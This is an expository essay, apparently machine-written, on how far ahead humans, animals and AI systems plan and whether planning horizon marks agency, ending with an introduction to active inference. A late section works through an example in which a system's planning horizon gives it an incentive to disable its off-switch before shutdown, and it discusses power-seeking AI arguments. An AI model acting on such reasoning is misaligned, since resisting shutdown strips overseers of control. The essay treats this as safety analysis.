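Latent learning and devaluation experiments, the latter of which spoil the food instead, each give one informative trial per animal. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a game that repeats the test on almost every turn, described in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*. The player first chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and to a blue one 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. Each screen offers two more symbols, each with its own chance of paying out money. Those chances drift slowly during the game, so the player has to keep learning.

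The informative turns are those with an unusual transition. Suppose a player chooses A, lands on blue and wins. A model-free player becomes more likely to choose A again because that choice was followed by a win. A player with a model of the game reasons that blue is now more attractive and that B is more likely to lead there. If the win raises the estimated value of blue by 0.2, it raises the value of B by 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and that of A by only 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so this player becomes more likely to switch to B.

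Daw and colleagues had 17 people play 201 turns each. The players tended to repeat a choice that had led to a win, as model-free learning predicts, but this tendency also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as planning predicts. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two strategies to each player's choices, the median weights were 61% model-free and 39% model-based. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity*, a later study of people with alcohol use disorder, also found a mixture of the two strategies.

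Activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, tracks the difference between expected and actual reward, and researchers had generally attributed this signal to a separate model-free system. But in brain scans, Daw and colleagues found that the signal reflected both model-free and model-based values, and that it was more model-based in players whose choices were too. It may therefore be wrong to look for a planner and a habit learner as two separate parts of a person.

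The 39% doesn't measure how well people can plan. According to *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control*, the original game gives players little incentive to use a model, so some of them may not have tried. A player could also learn a rule such as "after a win on blue, choose B", which would look like planning but involve no lookahead. The game also requires thinking only two steps ahead, as *Distinct developmental trajectories in the cognitive components of complex planning* points out, so it tests whether people use a model but can't show how far ahead they can look.

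### What many-step goals require

We can also infer that a system has a world model if it achieves things it could not achieve without one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a system that is reasonably good at a wide enough range of multi-stage goals must have learned how its environment works.

The environment is assumed to have a finite number of states, and the system can get from any state to any other. The probabilities of what an action will lead to in a given state never change. The system observes the state fully, has at least two actions, and never chooses at random. It can be given any goal from a large set and will act on it. The simplest goals are to be in a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. More complicated goals put these in a sequence or offer a choice between sequences.

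The *depth* of a goal, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. "Clean the kitchen, then the living room, then return to the charger" has a depth of 3, regardless of the size of the flat. Depth in this sense therefore differs from both lookahead depth and reach.

The system need not be perfect. Its failure rate δ is the largest share of the best possible chance of success that it loses on any goal. If the best possible system would reach a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this system must reach it at least 60% of the time. Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues show that one can work out an estimate P̂ from the system's choices alone, with an error of at most

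|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by offering the system bets. For example, the mouse on the icy floor goes the way it chose with probability 0.75, and it can choose between two goals. One is to press a left-hand lever and then succeed at most *r* times in 20 attempts to go right. The other is to press a right-hand lever and then succeed more than *r* times. The mouse can't control how often it slips, so the best it can do is bet on the more likely result, and the lever it presses reveals its bet. The chance of more than 14 successes is 62% and the chance of more than 15 is 41%, so an ideal mouse will bet on "more than *r*" when *r* is 14 or less and on "at most *r*" when *r* is 15 or more. An observer can infer from this switch that the probability of success is close to 15/20. Similar bets reveal the other probabilities in the environment.

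A less competent system may switch in the wrong place, but the estimate can be just as accurate if the system handles deeper goals. If the true probability is 0.75, a perfect system that handles goals of depth 101 guarantees an estimate within about 0.06 of it. A system with only a tenth of the best possible success rate gives the same guarantee if it handles goals of depth 1,001. But for rare events, the possible error can be large compared with the probability itself, so an imperfect system can be competent without having learned about some of them.

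Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained system failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to it. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the system learned to handle deeper goals.

The result does not apply to myopic systems. Suppose the mouse only ever has to be in a certain square at its next step. To get to the right-hand square, it only needs to know that going right is the better option. It would go right whether this works 60% or 90% of the time, so you can't tell which from its behaviour. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of a perfect myopic system put no useful limits on any of the probabilities. Being able to reach distant destinations is not enough for the theorem to apply either. A system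 that can steer to any single destination, however distant, isn't myopic, but its goals have a depth of only 1, and the error bound guarantees nothing at that depth.

The paper's title is a little stronger than its theorem. To plan, a system needs a model that it can consult. The theorem guarantees only that an observer who can set the system many goals could reconstruct a model from its responses. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would meet all the conditions, and the observer could extract the probabilities from it, but the table would not compute the consequences of any action. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a model, not that the system uses it to plan. There is separate evidence that some neural networks trained by model-free methods do plan.

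The theorem still improves on an older argument. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem, which people often take to mean that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that it shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good controller does not act at random. A controller that did the same thing in every state could satisfy it.

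Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to systems that choose at random, provided that they fail less than half the time, and to environments that the system observes only in part. A system cannot avoid learning about its environment by randomising, though its choices may give a less accurate estimate of that environment. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) raises a more basic objection: no system can be competent at everything in a big enough world. It argues for studying systems that are competent only in some areas, which is a more realistic picture of an animal or a person. Such systems would presumably have accurate models of those areas and poor ones elsewhere.

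### When looking further makes things worse

Looking further ahead helps only if the model is accurate enough. Suppose a model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, and one mistake makes all later predictions wrong. Its prediction for ten steps ahead will be right about 60% of the time, but its prediction for fifty steps ahead only about 8%.

Jiang and colleagues give a more precise explanation based on *overfitting*, in which a method learns chance features of its data along with the real patterns. They distinguish the γ used to evaluate a system, which is part of the problem, from the γ the system uses when it plans, which it can choose freely. Using the same value for both is right if the system's model is accurate, but often wrong if the system has had to estimate that model from limited experience.

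If the planning γ is zero, only immediate rewards matter. A system that knows these rewards will choose the same policy whatever it believes about where its actions lead, so errors in those beliefs do no harm. As γ increases, the choice depends more on these beliefs, and more policies could look best. In a world with 10 states and 2 actions, there are 1,024 policies. Jiang and colleagues prove that when γ is close to 1, at least 256 of them would be the best choice under some set of beliefs, unless the highest available reward is the same in every state. With so many candidates, a few unlucky observations are more likely to lead the system to choose a bad one.

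They tested this on 1,000 randomly generated worlds of that size, giving the planner between 5 and 50 short runs of experience from which to estimate its model. They judged the results with a γ of 0.99, a discount horizon of 100 steps. The planning γ that worked best averaged less than about 0.65, a horizon of under three steps, and rose as the planner got more data.

Lookahead depth was also tested in a larger problem whose rules the program knew exactly. The problem was too big to solve completely, so before each move the program simulated 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 possible continuations and judged its options by those. An intermediate depth again gave the best results for all three numbers of simulations, and the best depth increased with the number. A program with a perfect model can therefore still plan badly if it looks further ahead than it has computing time to examine properly.

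Planning over a short horizon can also lead to worse decisions. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari study planners with accurate models, for which the only reason to use a short horizon is to save computation. They identify features of the rewards and the environment that limit how much a planner loses by using one.

### Apes, jays and ravens

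Experiments on how far ahead animals plan usually measure the delay between a choice and its payoff. In *Apes save tools for future use* (2006), Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call reported that bonobos and orangutans chose suitable tools, carried them out of a room and kept them until they could use them, either one hour or 14 hours later.

As Scientific American reported, the researchers trained five bonobos and five orangutans to use a tool to get fruit from an apparatus. They then blocked access to the apparatus and let the apes take tools, some of which were useless. Each ape then went to a waiting room while someone removed the tools it had left behind. When it returned, it could reach the apparatus but needed the right tool to get the fruit. In a third experiment, the apes succeeded even though they could not see the apparatus when they chose.

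Mulcahy and Call also checked whether the apes had simply learned that carrying the tool brought a reward. They rewarded an ape for coming back with the tool, without requiring the ape to use it. According to Science News' *Mental Leap*, two of the four apes never brought the tool and the other two seldom did. This suggests that the apes in the earlier experiments carried the tool to use it, though four animals is a small sample.

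In 2007, Caroline Raby and colleagues published an experiment on western scrub-jays, which store food. The birds spent some mornings in a compartment where they got breakfast and others in one where they did not. One evening they had an unexpected chance to store pine nuts, and put most of them in the compartment without breakfast. They had never stored food there before, so past rewards for doing so could not explain their choice. However, an inherited tendency to store food wherever it has been scarce would lead to the same choice.

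Ravens are a useful comparison because they do not depend on tools in the wild. Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath (2017) taught ravens to put a stone into an apparatus to get food, and to trade a bottle cap to a person for food. The ravens then had to choose between the useful object and three useless ones, and could use the object they chose 15 minutes later or, in another experiment, 17 hours later. In some trials, the options also included a small piece of food they could eat immediately. The ravens chose the useful object far more often than chance, even when the small piece of food was available.

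Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, challenged the conclusion that the apes and ravens were planning, by simulating both tool studies with a model-free learner. The learner stores two kinds of number. One, *v*, is the value of doing something in a given situation, such as picking up a stone. The other, *w*, is the value of the situation itself, such as seeing the stone. After each step, both move towards the value of what comes next:

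change in v = α (u′ + w′ − v)

change in w = α (u′ + w′ − w)

Here u′ is the inborn value of the next thing the animal meets, w′ is its learned value, and α is the speed of learning, which Lind set to 0.2. Food had an inborn value of 6. The stone and the apparatus had none, but they could acquire learned value. If their *w* starts at zero and we ignore the small cost Lind gave each action, the value of the apparatus rises to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 the first time the raven gets food from it. The second time, the stone leads to an apparatus worth 1.2, so the value of the stone rises to 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. With enough repetition, both values approach 6.

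The small piece of food had a value of only 2 in the simulation. A well-trained raven therefore prefers the stone, and seems to show self-control, without considering what it will do with the stone later. The delay makes little difference because these values are long-term memories that last through a wait of 15 minutes or 17 hours. A simpler learner that stored only *v*, and gave no learned value to the stone or the apparatus, could not reproduce the results and increasingly took the small piece of food.

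Lind ran the simulation with 500 virtual animals for each study. It reproduced the main patterns, including the ravens' better performance. The ravens had been trained more thoroughly, with 35 practice trials for the bottle cap, and had already learned that the other objects were useless. However, the simulated ravens did worse with the stone than the real ones, which Lind attributes to the real birds' experience with people and objects. The simulation also overestimated how often the apes would bring the tool when they did not need to use it. Lind suggests that a larger penalty for useless actions would reduce this difference.

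The simulation shows that an animal could pass these tests without planning, but not that the apes and ravens did so. Lind claims only that one cannot rule it out. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* describes the question of planning in ravens as still open. It also argues that birds have abilities beyond learned associations, since chicks with no previous experience can get around a barrier by moving away from what they want. This is evidence against explaining all bird behaviour by association, but it does not settle whether the ravens' use of stones involved planning.

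A delay of 17 hours measures only reach. The ravens' choices reliably led to food the next day, but this could happen with a lookahead depth of zero. A better test would change something between training and the choice, as with the two mice at the fork. For example, a raven could watch someone replace the apparatus with one that accepts only sticks, and then choose between a stone and a stick. A planner would take the stick, while a raven that relied on stored values would take the stone. Lind also recommends withholding rewards during the test, as in devaluation experiments. The apes and ravens got food for correct choices throughout nearly all the tests, so they could keep learning.

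### How many moves ahead people look

Lookahead depth is easier to study in people because they are willing to play games. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a version of noughts and crosses on a 4-by-9 board, where the first player to get four in a row wins. The game has about 12 million billion possible unfinished positions, too many for anyone to search, but its rules can be learned in a minute.

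Researchers cannot see how far ahead a player is looking, so van Opheusden and colleagues inferred it from the player's moves with a computer model. The model scores each position by counting patterns such as three in a row. It then explores continuations, concentrating on the line of play that currently looks best for both sides and discarding moves that look bad. It also skips some patterns at random, because people overlook patterns too. The team fitted the model to each player and defined planning depth as the length of the best line in the model's search.

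This makes planning depth a property of the fitted model, so it matters how well the model describes people. In games between 40 people, the model predicted 41% of their moves exactly, much better than chance. It also predicted which squares players looked at and, less accurately, how long they thought. Another group of players tried to tell its moves from human ones and were right only 55% of the time. Together, these results make the depth estimate more believable, though a model could do fairly well on all these tests and still be wrong about the depth.

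In another experiment, 30 people played in five sessions. Their planning depth increased by about a quarter of a move per session, and they overlooked fewer patterns. Their playing strength increased by about 90 points on the Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. Depth also increased with practice outside the laboratory, among 1,000 users of a mobile phone version of the game.

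When the time limit rose from 5 to 20 seconds per move, people planned further ahead but did not play better, apparently because they also overlooked more patterns. Jiang and colleagues also found that deeper search did not help by itself, although the likely reason in this experiment was inattention.

The model fitted individual players best with a depth of 4 to 6 moves, which is more than players usually report and more than earlier studies found. Van Opheusden and colleagues warn against concluding that people have a definite plan for each of those moves. In the model, errors build up along each line of play, so it plans the first few moves firmly and the later ones loosely. The model also often keeps searching when this no longer affects its choice, which might inflate the estimated depth.

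People may also look less far ahead in a game they have just learned. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* compares a model of these beginners with a model of experts. The expert model searches about five moves ahead, a depth taken from van Opheusden and colleagues' data. The beginner model searches less deeply and judges positions more simply.

Another approach is to design problems that require a certain depth of planning. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, people traced a path through a grid on their phones to collect all the gems without visiting any point twice. In some grids, always going to the nearest gem works. In others it leads to a dead end, and the player has to plan for up to eight gems at once. Solving one of these harder grids is more direct evidence of lookahead, though a player can also do it by a lucky guess. The study counts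 depth in gems, and a plan for five gems may involve many more than five steps along the grid. It notes that planning depth has no unique definition, so a depth of five gems is not directly comparable to a depth of five moves in four-in-a-row.

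## Planning horizon as a criterion of agency

Writers differ on how planning relates to agency, and knowing how far ahead a system plans does not settle the question. Some make planning a condition of agency. Others treat it as the mark of a special kind of agent, as one of several respects in which agency comes in degrees, or as a warning of danger. Requiring a system to plan is also different from requiring it to plan far ahead, and the writers who make planning a condition require only a very short horizon.

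### Planning as a condition

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examines the argument that advanced AI systems might seek power over people. The argument concerns systems capable of "agentic planning", which use models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Carlsmith considers this much the same as agency, but emphasises planning because people use the word "trying" loosely. People might say that a microwave is trying to warm their food, for example, but would hardly say that it is planning to.

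An agentic planner uses a model of how its outputs affect the world to select outputs that lead to outcomes it rates highly. It needn't do this literally, as long as an observer can predict its behavior by assuming that it does. AlphaGo and MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves, both qualify, but thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling down hills do not. Carlsmith is unsure about AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. It carries out complex strategies over long periods, but this doesn't show that it represents the long-term consequences of its actions.

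Carlsmith sets no minimum planning horizon. Objectives need not be long-term, and a plan can consist of a single action. A chess program that worked out the result of each legal move, without considering the opponent's reply, could therefore be an agentic planner.

Bent's minimum requirements for agency include multi-step planning, though two steps would presumably be enough. Bent treats duration separately, as a dimension called temporal coherence, which is how well a system keeps its operation consistent over time by maintaining and updating a memory. The example at the lowest level is a smart home system that maintains temperature settings and remembers its users' recent preferences. Nothing in the description suggests that this system plans multiple steps ahead, so by Bent's own minimum requirements it should not be on the scale.

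Bent's proposal is about which AI systems researchers should call agents. Bent uses "agenticness" instead of "agency" to avoid the philosophical weight of the older word. A bacterium that seems to act without planning is therefore not an objection to Bent's proposal, though it would be an objection to the same planning requirement in a general theory of agency.

### Plans as commitments

The philosopher Michael Bratman treats planning agency as one kind of goal-directed agency, so a creature can be an agent without it. According to Ferrero's summary of the theory in *Agency and time* (2022), a planning agent has future-directed intentions, which are commitments that settle now what the agent will do later. These intentions belong to larger plans that are usually incomplete. For example, someone who decides on Monday to fly to New York on Friday stops deliberating about whether to go, starts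 working out how to get to the airport, and turns down an invitation to dinner on Friday.

Commitments save the effort of deciding the same thing again, and they help people resist temptation. Suppose someone can have 6 units of reward on day 10 or 10 units on day 12. They value each reward by dividing it by one plus the number of days until it arrives, which is a form of *hyperbolic discounting*. On day 0, the smaller reward is worth 6/11, or 0.55, and the larger one 10/13, or 0.77, so they plan to wait. On day 10, the smaller reward is worth 6 and the larger one only 10/3, or 3.33, so they take the smaller one. Someone who discounts by a constant factor of 0.9 per day never changes their mind this way, because they always value the larger reward 1.35 times as much as the smaller one.

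The person who gives in could see both rewards from the start, so looking further ahead would not help them. They need an intention that stays in place when their preferences change. Commitment is therefore different from lookahead depth. A chess program can search many moves ahead without committing to a plan if it starts a new search after each move. Bratman's imagined "frictionless deliberators", who have all the time and information they need to deliberate, could also reconsider everything at every moment, so they would have less use for settled plans than we do.

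Ferrero makes a related distinction between merely *continuous* and *unified* activities. People can't act directly on the distant future, so they have to build any long activity from momentary actions. In a merely continuous activity, such as following a trail of breadcrumbs, a person takes each step in response to what is nearby. In a unified activity, such as building a house, the builder takes each step because of its place in the whole. Following a trail could take longer than building a house, so duration doesn't distinguish the two.

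Ferrero thinks nonhuman animals seem to act only in the continuous way. They can build a nest or a beehive by instinct, without having to understand its overall structure, but they cannot build a house this way. Natural selection can still favour such behaviour for its long-term benefits. Most nonhuman species may act only in the continuous way, but the experiments on apes, jays and ravens leave open whether all do.

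### Planning as one dimension among several

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) names four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination, rather than dividing systems into agents and non-agents. Casper and colleagues use the same four in their index. For example, someone who compiles a literature review with a search engine has to type the queries, choose the papers and write the text, while a more agentic system could produce the review given only the topic.

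One of the four characteristics is long-term planning. Chan and colleagues define this as the degree to which a system's designers built or trained it to make decisions that depend on one another over time in pursuit of a goal, to make predictions over a long time horizon, or both. This definition is a problem because it counts prediction alone as planning, and a system can predict the future without planning for it.

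Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes a profile with five dimensions:

- *Goal-directedness* is the tendency to seek out and maintain certain states. It is higher in a system that works out which actions lead to which outcomes and how valuable those outcomes are.
- *Autonomy* is the ability to start acting without someone else's prompting and, at a higher level, to rely on learning more than on built-in knowledge.
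- *Efficacy* is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help.
- *Planning* is higher the further ahead a system can plan.
- *Intentionality* is the ability to act for reasons. Dung thinks that having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons, and to endorse or revise them, is enough for this.

Dung doesn't add up the scores, because one system may be more of an agent than another in some respects and less in others. Bacteria have the first three properties to a minimal degree but neither of the last two. People with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, lack efficacy but score highly on everything else, and Dung still regards them as agents.

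Following the philosopher Patrick Butlin, Dung's lowest level of planning requires only a learned sensitivity to *instrumental value*, the value something has because of what it makes possible later. Programs trained by reinforcement learning have this sensitivity because they learn to maximise total reward rather than immediate reward. The model-free mouse that learned to choose a long corridor with ten crumbs at the end would also have it, though it never looks ahead. The mouse that makes the same choice by searching differs mainly in its goal-directedness, because Dung counts the use of a model as part of goal-directedness.

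The requirement that the sensitivity be learned is meant to exclude rigid instincts, but it makes some programs hard to classify. A traditional chess program gets the rules from a programmer instead of learning them, but it works out for itself that giving up a bishop now will allow checkmate in four moves. If this discovery counts as hard-wired, a program that searches ahead has no capacity for planning, while a model-free learner has some. It would be better to count the discovery as planning, since the programmer didn't supply it.

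### The scale of a system's goals

In *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, Levin (2019) proposes a measure that covers space as well as time. In physics, a light cone contains everything that light from an event could reach. Levin's *cognitive light cone* contains the events that a system can measure, model and try to affect, and it sets the scale of the system's goals. Richard Ngo's account of goal-directedness also includes "scale", which means roughly that a system takes account of effects far away in space or time.

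Levin applies the idea to bodies as well as minds. An axolotl, a kind of salamander, can regrow a lost limb, and growth stops when the limb is complete. No single cell has a target for the length of a limb, so Levin ascribes the goal to the cells as a group. By "goal" he means, as an engineer would, a state that a feedback system works to bring about. A large light cone therefore doesn't imply planning. The cells restore a structure far larger than any of them, over a long period, but this doesn't show that they work out the steps beforehand.

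Measuring, modelling and trying to affect something also do not always occur together. For example, an astronomer can measure a galaxy that she has no hope of affecting. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* separates two cones, one for the states that an agent can physically get into and one for how far its goals extend, which it calls "care". Someone who gives money to protect a forest in the year 2200 has a goal well beyond any state they will ever be in. The distinction is useful, but it means that two systems with equally distant goals may differ greatly in how well they can foresee or influence what happens.

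### Leaving the horizon out

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, also hold that agency comes in degrees. The degree depends on a system's affordances (the range of actions open to it), its goal-directedness and its intelligence, which includes knowledge and reasoning. They do not list the planning horizon as a separate factor, but they regard planning as a special kind of reasoning, so a longer horizon would count as part of intelligence.

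Besides narrowing an AI system's knowledge or restricting its actions, the paper suggests making it safer by limiting it to a short planning horizon, so that it cannot form complex and dangerous plans. Michael Cohen, a co-author, and other colleagues had already argued in *Science* in 2024 that long-term planning agents need special regulation. Both proposals use the planning horizon to judge how dangerous an agent may be rather than whether a system is an agent.

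Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, characterise agents by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They note that some definitions of an AI agent emphasise long periods of time while others mention only objectives, and argue that what matters is how complex a goal the system can pursue. Turning off a light is simpler than finding a life partner or choosing an interest rate for a national economy. A goal is more complex when it has many sub-goals, when those sub-goals conflict, or when the system has to meet constraints along the way.

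Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest plan length only as a rough indicator of a goal's complexity. A night watchman who walks the same round forty times carries out a longer plan than a surgeon who has three minutes to stop a patient bleeding without damaging a nerve, but the watchman's goal is much simpler. Their two strict requirements, that an agent pursue a goal and be able to influence its environment, do not mention time.

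### A bacterium and a one-step chooser

If agency requires planning, *E. coli* is not an agent, because it responds to changes in sugar concentration without working out where it will be next. Yet it meets all three of Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency. Anyone who holds that agency requires planning has to explain why those conditions are not enough.

Carlsmith can reply that the definition has a narrower purpose. The argument about AI systems seeking power is that power would help them achieve their objectives, which gives a system a reason to seek power only if the system can take such consequences into account. *E. coli* can't, so excluding it makes sense for that argument. But this only justifies studying agentic planners and doesn't show that nothing else acts.

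Habits are less of a problem for a planning criterion. A rat that presses a lever out of habit isn't planning, but the same rat may plan at other times. Carlsmith doesn't require a system to plan in all circumstances, and notes that people pull their hands away from a hot stove by reflex. If agency requires the capacity to plan, the rat can still count as an agent while it acts out of habit. The bacterium still wouldn't qualify, because as far as anyone knows it never plans.

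A long horizon is even harder to defend as a necessary condition for agency than planning itself. The mouse on the icy floor has a one-step task, yet it is an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition because it changes its aim when the ice changes. Adding five more squares would make the task harder, but it is difficult to see why the mouse would become an agent only then.

A system that looks only one step ahead needn't behave short-sightedly, because it can value things at the next step that tend to be useful later. This is why the mouse in the T-shaped maze, which looked only one step ahead, still visited the cue first. Similarly, a chess program that considers only its next move can play well if it is good at judging the resulting positions. However, a system that looks one step ahead and cares only about food can't pursue anything else as a means to getting it.

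### A route planner and a climate model

A long planning horizon is not enough for agency by Carlsmith's criteria. The route planner has one, but Carlsmith excludes systems that merely generate plans without using them to select outputs that promote their own objectives. He cannot be excluding them simply because they produce text or pictures instead of movement, since he allows that a system that only answers questions could be an agent.

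The relevant difference is what the planner's model covers. An ordinary route planner models what would happen if a car turned left at a certain junction, but not what would happen if the planner *displayed* one route rather than another. Suppose engineers replace it with a planner that predicts how drivers will respond to its advice, and sends some of them on a detour to keep the main road clear. The new planner chooses its outputs by their effects on traffic, so it comes much closer to meeting Carlsmith's definition, even though it may look no further ahead than the old one.

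A climate model can predict temperatures a century from now by simulating the atmosphere and oceans over a very large number of steps, but it selects nothing and has no preference for one climate over another. Under Chan and colleagues' definition, which counts long-range prediction by itself as long-term planning, extending the model's forecast from 50 to 100 years would raise its score for that characteristic. They could reply that the model scores very low on the other three characteristics, and that they intended the four to work together. It would still be odd for a longer forecast to increase the model's agency at all. Dung quotes the same definition but avoids this result by also requiring sensitivity to instrumental value, which the climate model lacks.

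Bengio and colleagues explain how a system that only makes predictions can become part of an agent. Someone repeatedly asks it how to achieve a goal, carries out the answer and tells it what happened. A controller could use the climate model in this way. Each year, it would enter new measurements, use the model to compare ways of reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, choose the one that best keeps warming below a target and release the necessary particles. The combined system would have an objective and act on it. The model forecasts a century ahead with or without the controller, so its horizon cannot be what makes the combined system an agent.

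Predictions can also influence the world without a controller. An election forecast can affect how people vote, and a climate forecast can affect how much carbon dioxide they emit. This isn't enough to make the forecaster an agent, since a sprinkler on a timer affects the world too. The forecaster would be more like an agent if it came to favour predictions because of what they cause. Chan and colleagues cite research showing that some training procedures can give a predictive system an incentive to change its users' interests instead of predicting them better. Such a system could become more of an agent by learning to influence what people click on next, which requires hardly any lookahead.

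### Where to draw the line

Any numerical cut-off for the planning horizon needs a unit. If the unit is a step, the length of a plan depends on how one divides up the task. The corridor with ten crumbs at the end is 15 steps long if each square counts as a step, but "go to the end of the corridor" could also count as a single step. If the unit is time, a threshold of a week would exclude every insect that lives for a day, however well it planned. A threshold measured in lifetimes would avoid this, but it is unclear how it would apply to software that people can copy and restart.

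Thresholds of one and two steps have a rationale that doesn't depend on the choice of unit. A system that works out at least one consequence of its actions does something that a purely model-free system does not, and this threshold fits Carlsmith's definition. A system that works out two successive consequences can choose something it does not want for its own sake because of what it will make possible, which gives Bent a reason to ask for more than one step. Extending the horizon from 30 steps to 31 adds no comparable ability.

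In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin develops his framework further and gives a general argument against drawing a sharp line between agents and non-agents. Engineers can combine living cells and robotics in any proportion, so they could build a series of intermediate cases for any supposed difference between the two. Levin concludes that the question is how much agency a system has and of what kind, and that experiments should settle it by showing which way of treating the system gives the best prediction and control. Saying that a thermos *knows* whether to keep its contents hot or cold doesn't help anyone predict or control it, but predicting the path of a living mouse on a hill takes more than Newton's laws.

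This argument works well against a line at 30 steps. It is weaker against the line between working out no consequences and working out one, because two ends of a series can differ even when intermediate cases connect them. Still, this second line is less sharp than it seems, since Carlsmith requires only something close enough to planning, and Daw and colleagues found that people's choices often reflect a mixture of planning and stored values.

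The right cut-off for a dangerous planning horizon depends on the situation. Suppose a system earns one unit of reward per day, and someone will switch it off at the end of day 10. It can disable the switch, which takes a day and forfeits that day's reward. If it considers the rewards for 12 days, including the current one, it has a reason to disable the switch on day 1, because it will get 11 units instead of 10. If it considers only 5 days, it has no reason to do so until day 8, when it can get 4 units instead of 3. With a horizon of 3 days, it has no reason until day 10.

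Only a horizon of one or two days removes the incentive in this example. If disabling the switch took seven days, any horizon up to 14 days would remove the incentive. The safe limit therefore depends on how long the dangerous action takes to pay off, which the designers may not know. Choosing a horizon shorter than the time until the shutdown is not enough, because if the system keeps making new plans, the shutdown will eventually fall within its horizon.

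### Degrees, combinations and kinds

Without a cut-off, a longer horizon can still count as making a system more of an agent. This avoids an arbitrary number, but the number of steps is a poor basis for comparison by itself. A chess program may look twenty moves ahead on its board, while a dog fetching a stick may look only a few seconds ahead in a far more complicated world. Depth alone would rank the chess program higher. It helps to consider what a system's model covers as well. Carlsmith's separate condition of strategic awareness requires the model to represent the results of gaining power over people and the real world. AlphaGo fails this condition because its model covers only the Go board. Levin's light cone similarly includes space as well as time.

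A longer planning horizon doesn't always improve performance. Jiang and colleagues found that a planner with an inaccurate model often does better with a shorter one. A system that shortens its horizon because it has recognised the limits of its knowledge does not seem to become less of an agent.

A better reply is that the horizon counts only in a system that already has goals and acts on them. This deals with the route planner, the climate model and the oak. One could combine the scores by multiplying them, so that a system with a zero for goals would score zero overall, however long its horizon. But a person with locked-in syndrome would also score zero, because they lack efficacy. Bent's approach of setting minimum conditions first and then measuring degrees is more flexible, though whether locked-in people qualify depends on how one states the minimum. If the minimum is having a goal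 and acting on it, a bacterium with a horizon of zero qualifies. The horizon then only helps to describe systems that already count as agents.

Bratman's approach allows a bacterium to be an agent without being a planning agent, so the existence of agents that do not plan is no objection to it. It is still difficult to identify which agents plan, because neither long activities nor distant results are good evidence of planning.

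Planning agency may not be a single kind. Ferrero lists several roles that plans play for people, such as laying out steps, ending deliberation, guiding later conduct and protecting it from temptation, and says that these may be partly independent. A chess program lays out a long series of moves but may abandon it after the opponent's next turn. Someone who has resolved never to smoke again has hardly any steps to lay out, but may follow that resolution for forty years.

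## How active inference turns prediction into planning

Requiring agents to plan doesn't explain how a system could come to plan. Active inference offers an explanation that begins with perception. It belongs to a family of theories called *predictive processing*, which hold that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct its model of the world.

If you pick up an empty milk carton that you believe is full, your hand shoots upwards because your brain predicted a heavier carton. The error leads you to revise your belief about the carton. How far a belief shifts depends on *precision*, which is how reliable the brain takes a signal to be. For example, a creak should change your mind less in a storm than on a still night.

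The predictions come from a *generative model*, a probabilistic model of how hidden causes, including one's own actions, produce observations. Active inference adds action as a second way to remove a prediction error. If you predict a body temperature of 37 degrees and it starts to fall, you can conclude that you are getting cold or put on a coat to make the prediction come true.

### Free energy in the present

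*Variational free energy* measures how badly a system's beliefs and model fit what it is observing. Let *o* be the observation, *s* the hidden state of the world, *q* the system's beliefs about that state, and *p* the probabilities in its generative model. There are three equivalent ways to write it:

F = E_q[ ln q(s) − ln p(o, s) ]

F = D[ q(s) ‖ p(s | o) ] − ln p(o)

F = D[ q(s) ‖ p(s) ] − E_q[ ln p(o | s) ]

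E_q is an average over the system's beliefs. D measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero if they are the same and positive otherwise. In the second line, D is the gap between the system's beliefs and those that Bayes' rule would give. The other term, −ln p(o), is the *surprise*, which is large when the model gives the observation a low probability. Because D is never negative, free energy is never lower than surprise, and the difference shrinks as the system's beliefs get closer to those given by Bayes' rule.

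The third line is easier to calculate. Its first term, *complexity*, measures how far the system's beliefs have moved from its earlier ones. The second term subtracts *accuracy*, which measures how well the new beliefs account for the observation. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley note in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) that the complexity term reduces the risk of overfitting to a particular observation.

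Suppose a mouse knows that a weasel is in one of two burrows and considers them equally likely. It then hears a rustle from the left burrow. The probability of hearing this is 0.8 if the weasel is there and 0.2 if it isn't. The table gives the free energy of three beliefs the mouse might adopt, measured in *nats*, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. One bit is about 0.69 nats.

| Belief that the weasel is on the left | Complexity | Minus accuracy | Free energy |
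|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.92 |

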